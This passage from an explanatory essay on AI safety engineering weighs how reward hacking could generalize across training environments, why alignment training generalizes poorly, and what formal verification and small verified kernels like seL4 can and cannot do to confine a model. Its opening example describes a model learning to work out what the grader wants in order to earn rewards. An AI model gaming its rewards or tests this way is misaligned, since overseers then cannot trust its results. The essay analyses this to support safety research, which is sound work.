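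A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks spread evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards on 100 tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader wants might earn them on all 1,000. If the developer spreads the same tasks over 100 environments, the trick can earn rewards on only ten, but the habit might still earn them on all 1,000.

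This theory could help developers anticipate a problem because it makes a prediction they can test before training a larger model. But it predicts only a tendency, and developers also need to know how strong that tendency will be. The Comet's investigators could at least say that the lifespans of supposedly identical cabins might differ ninefold, but AI developers have no comparable range for how often a new model will break its rules.

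They also have trouble predicting what their own safety training will do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious limitation for a method that is supposed to work in situations nobody has tested.

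A more ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, this would require a model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way of checking that the AI's actions satisfy it. LeCun has a similar aim in TIME, where he proposes building objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them.

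The checking is becoming easier as AI gets better at writing proofs that a computer can verify. The other two parts are harder. For an agent with internet access, they would be a description of how people and companies might respond to it and a precise definition of harm. If either was wrong, the agent could hurt someone despite a valid proof. Boeing's MCAS software similarly followed a flawed specification.

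Proofs are more practical for small programs with a narrow job. In a piece reprinted by IEEE PSES, Leveson compares two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. One in Ontario had about 6,000 lines of simple code, and engineers could check it with mathematical methods as well as tests. The other, planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England, had about 100,000 lines and also helped to control the reactor, so engineers could not use the mathematical methods on it.

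Nobody can make a frontier model that simple, but the software that confines it can be much smaller. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, matched its specification in fewer than 10,000 lines. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover mistakes such as connecting the wrong cable or granting an agent too much access. Developers could still build an isolated environment on such software without first understanding the model inside it.
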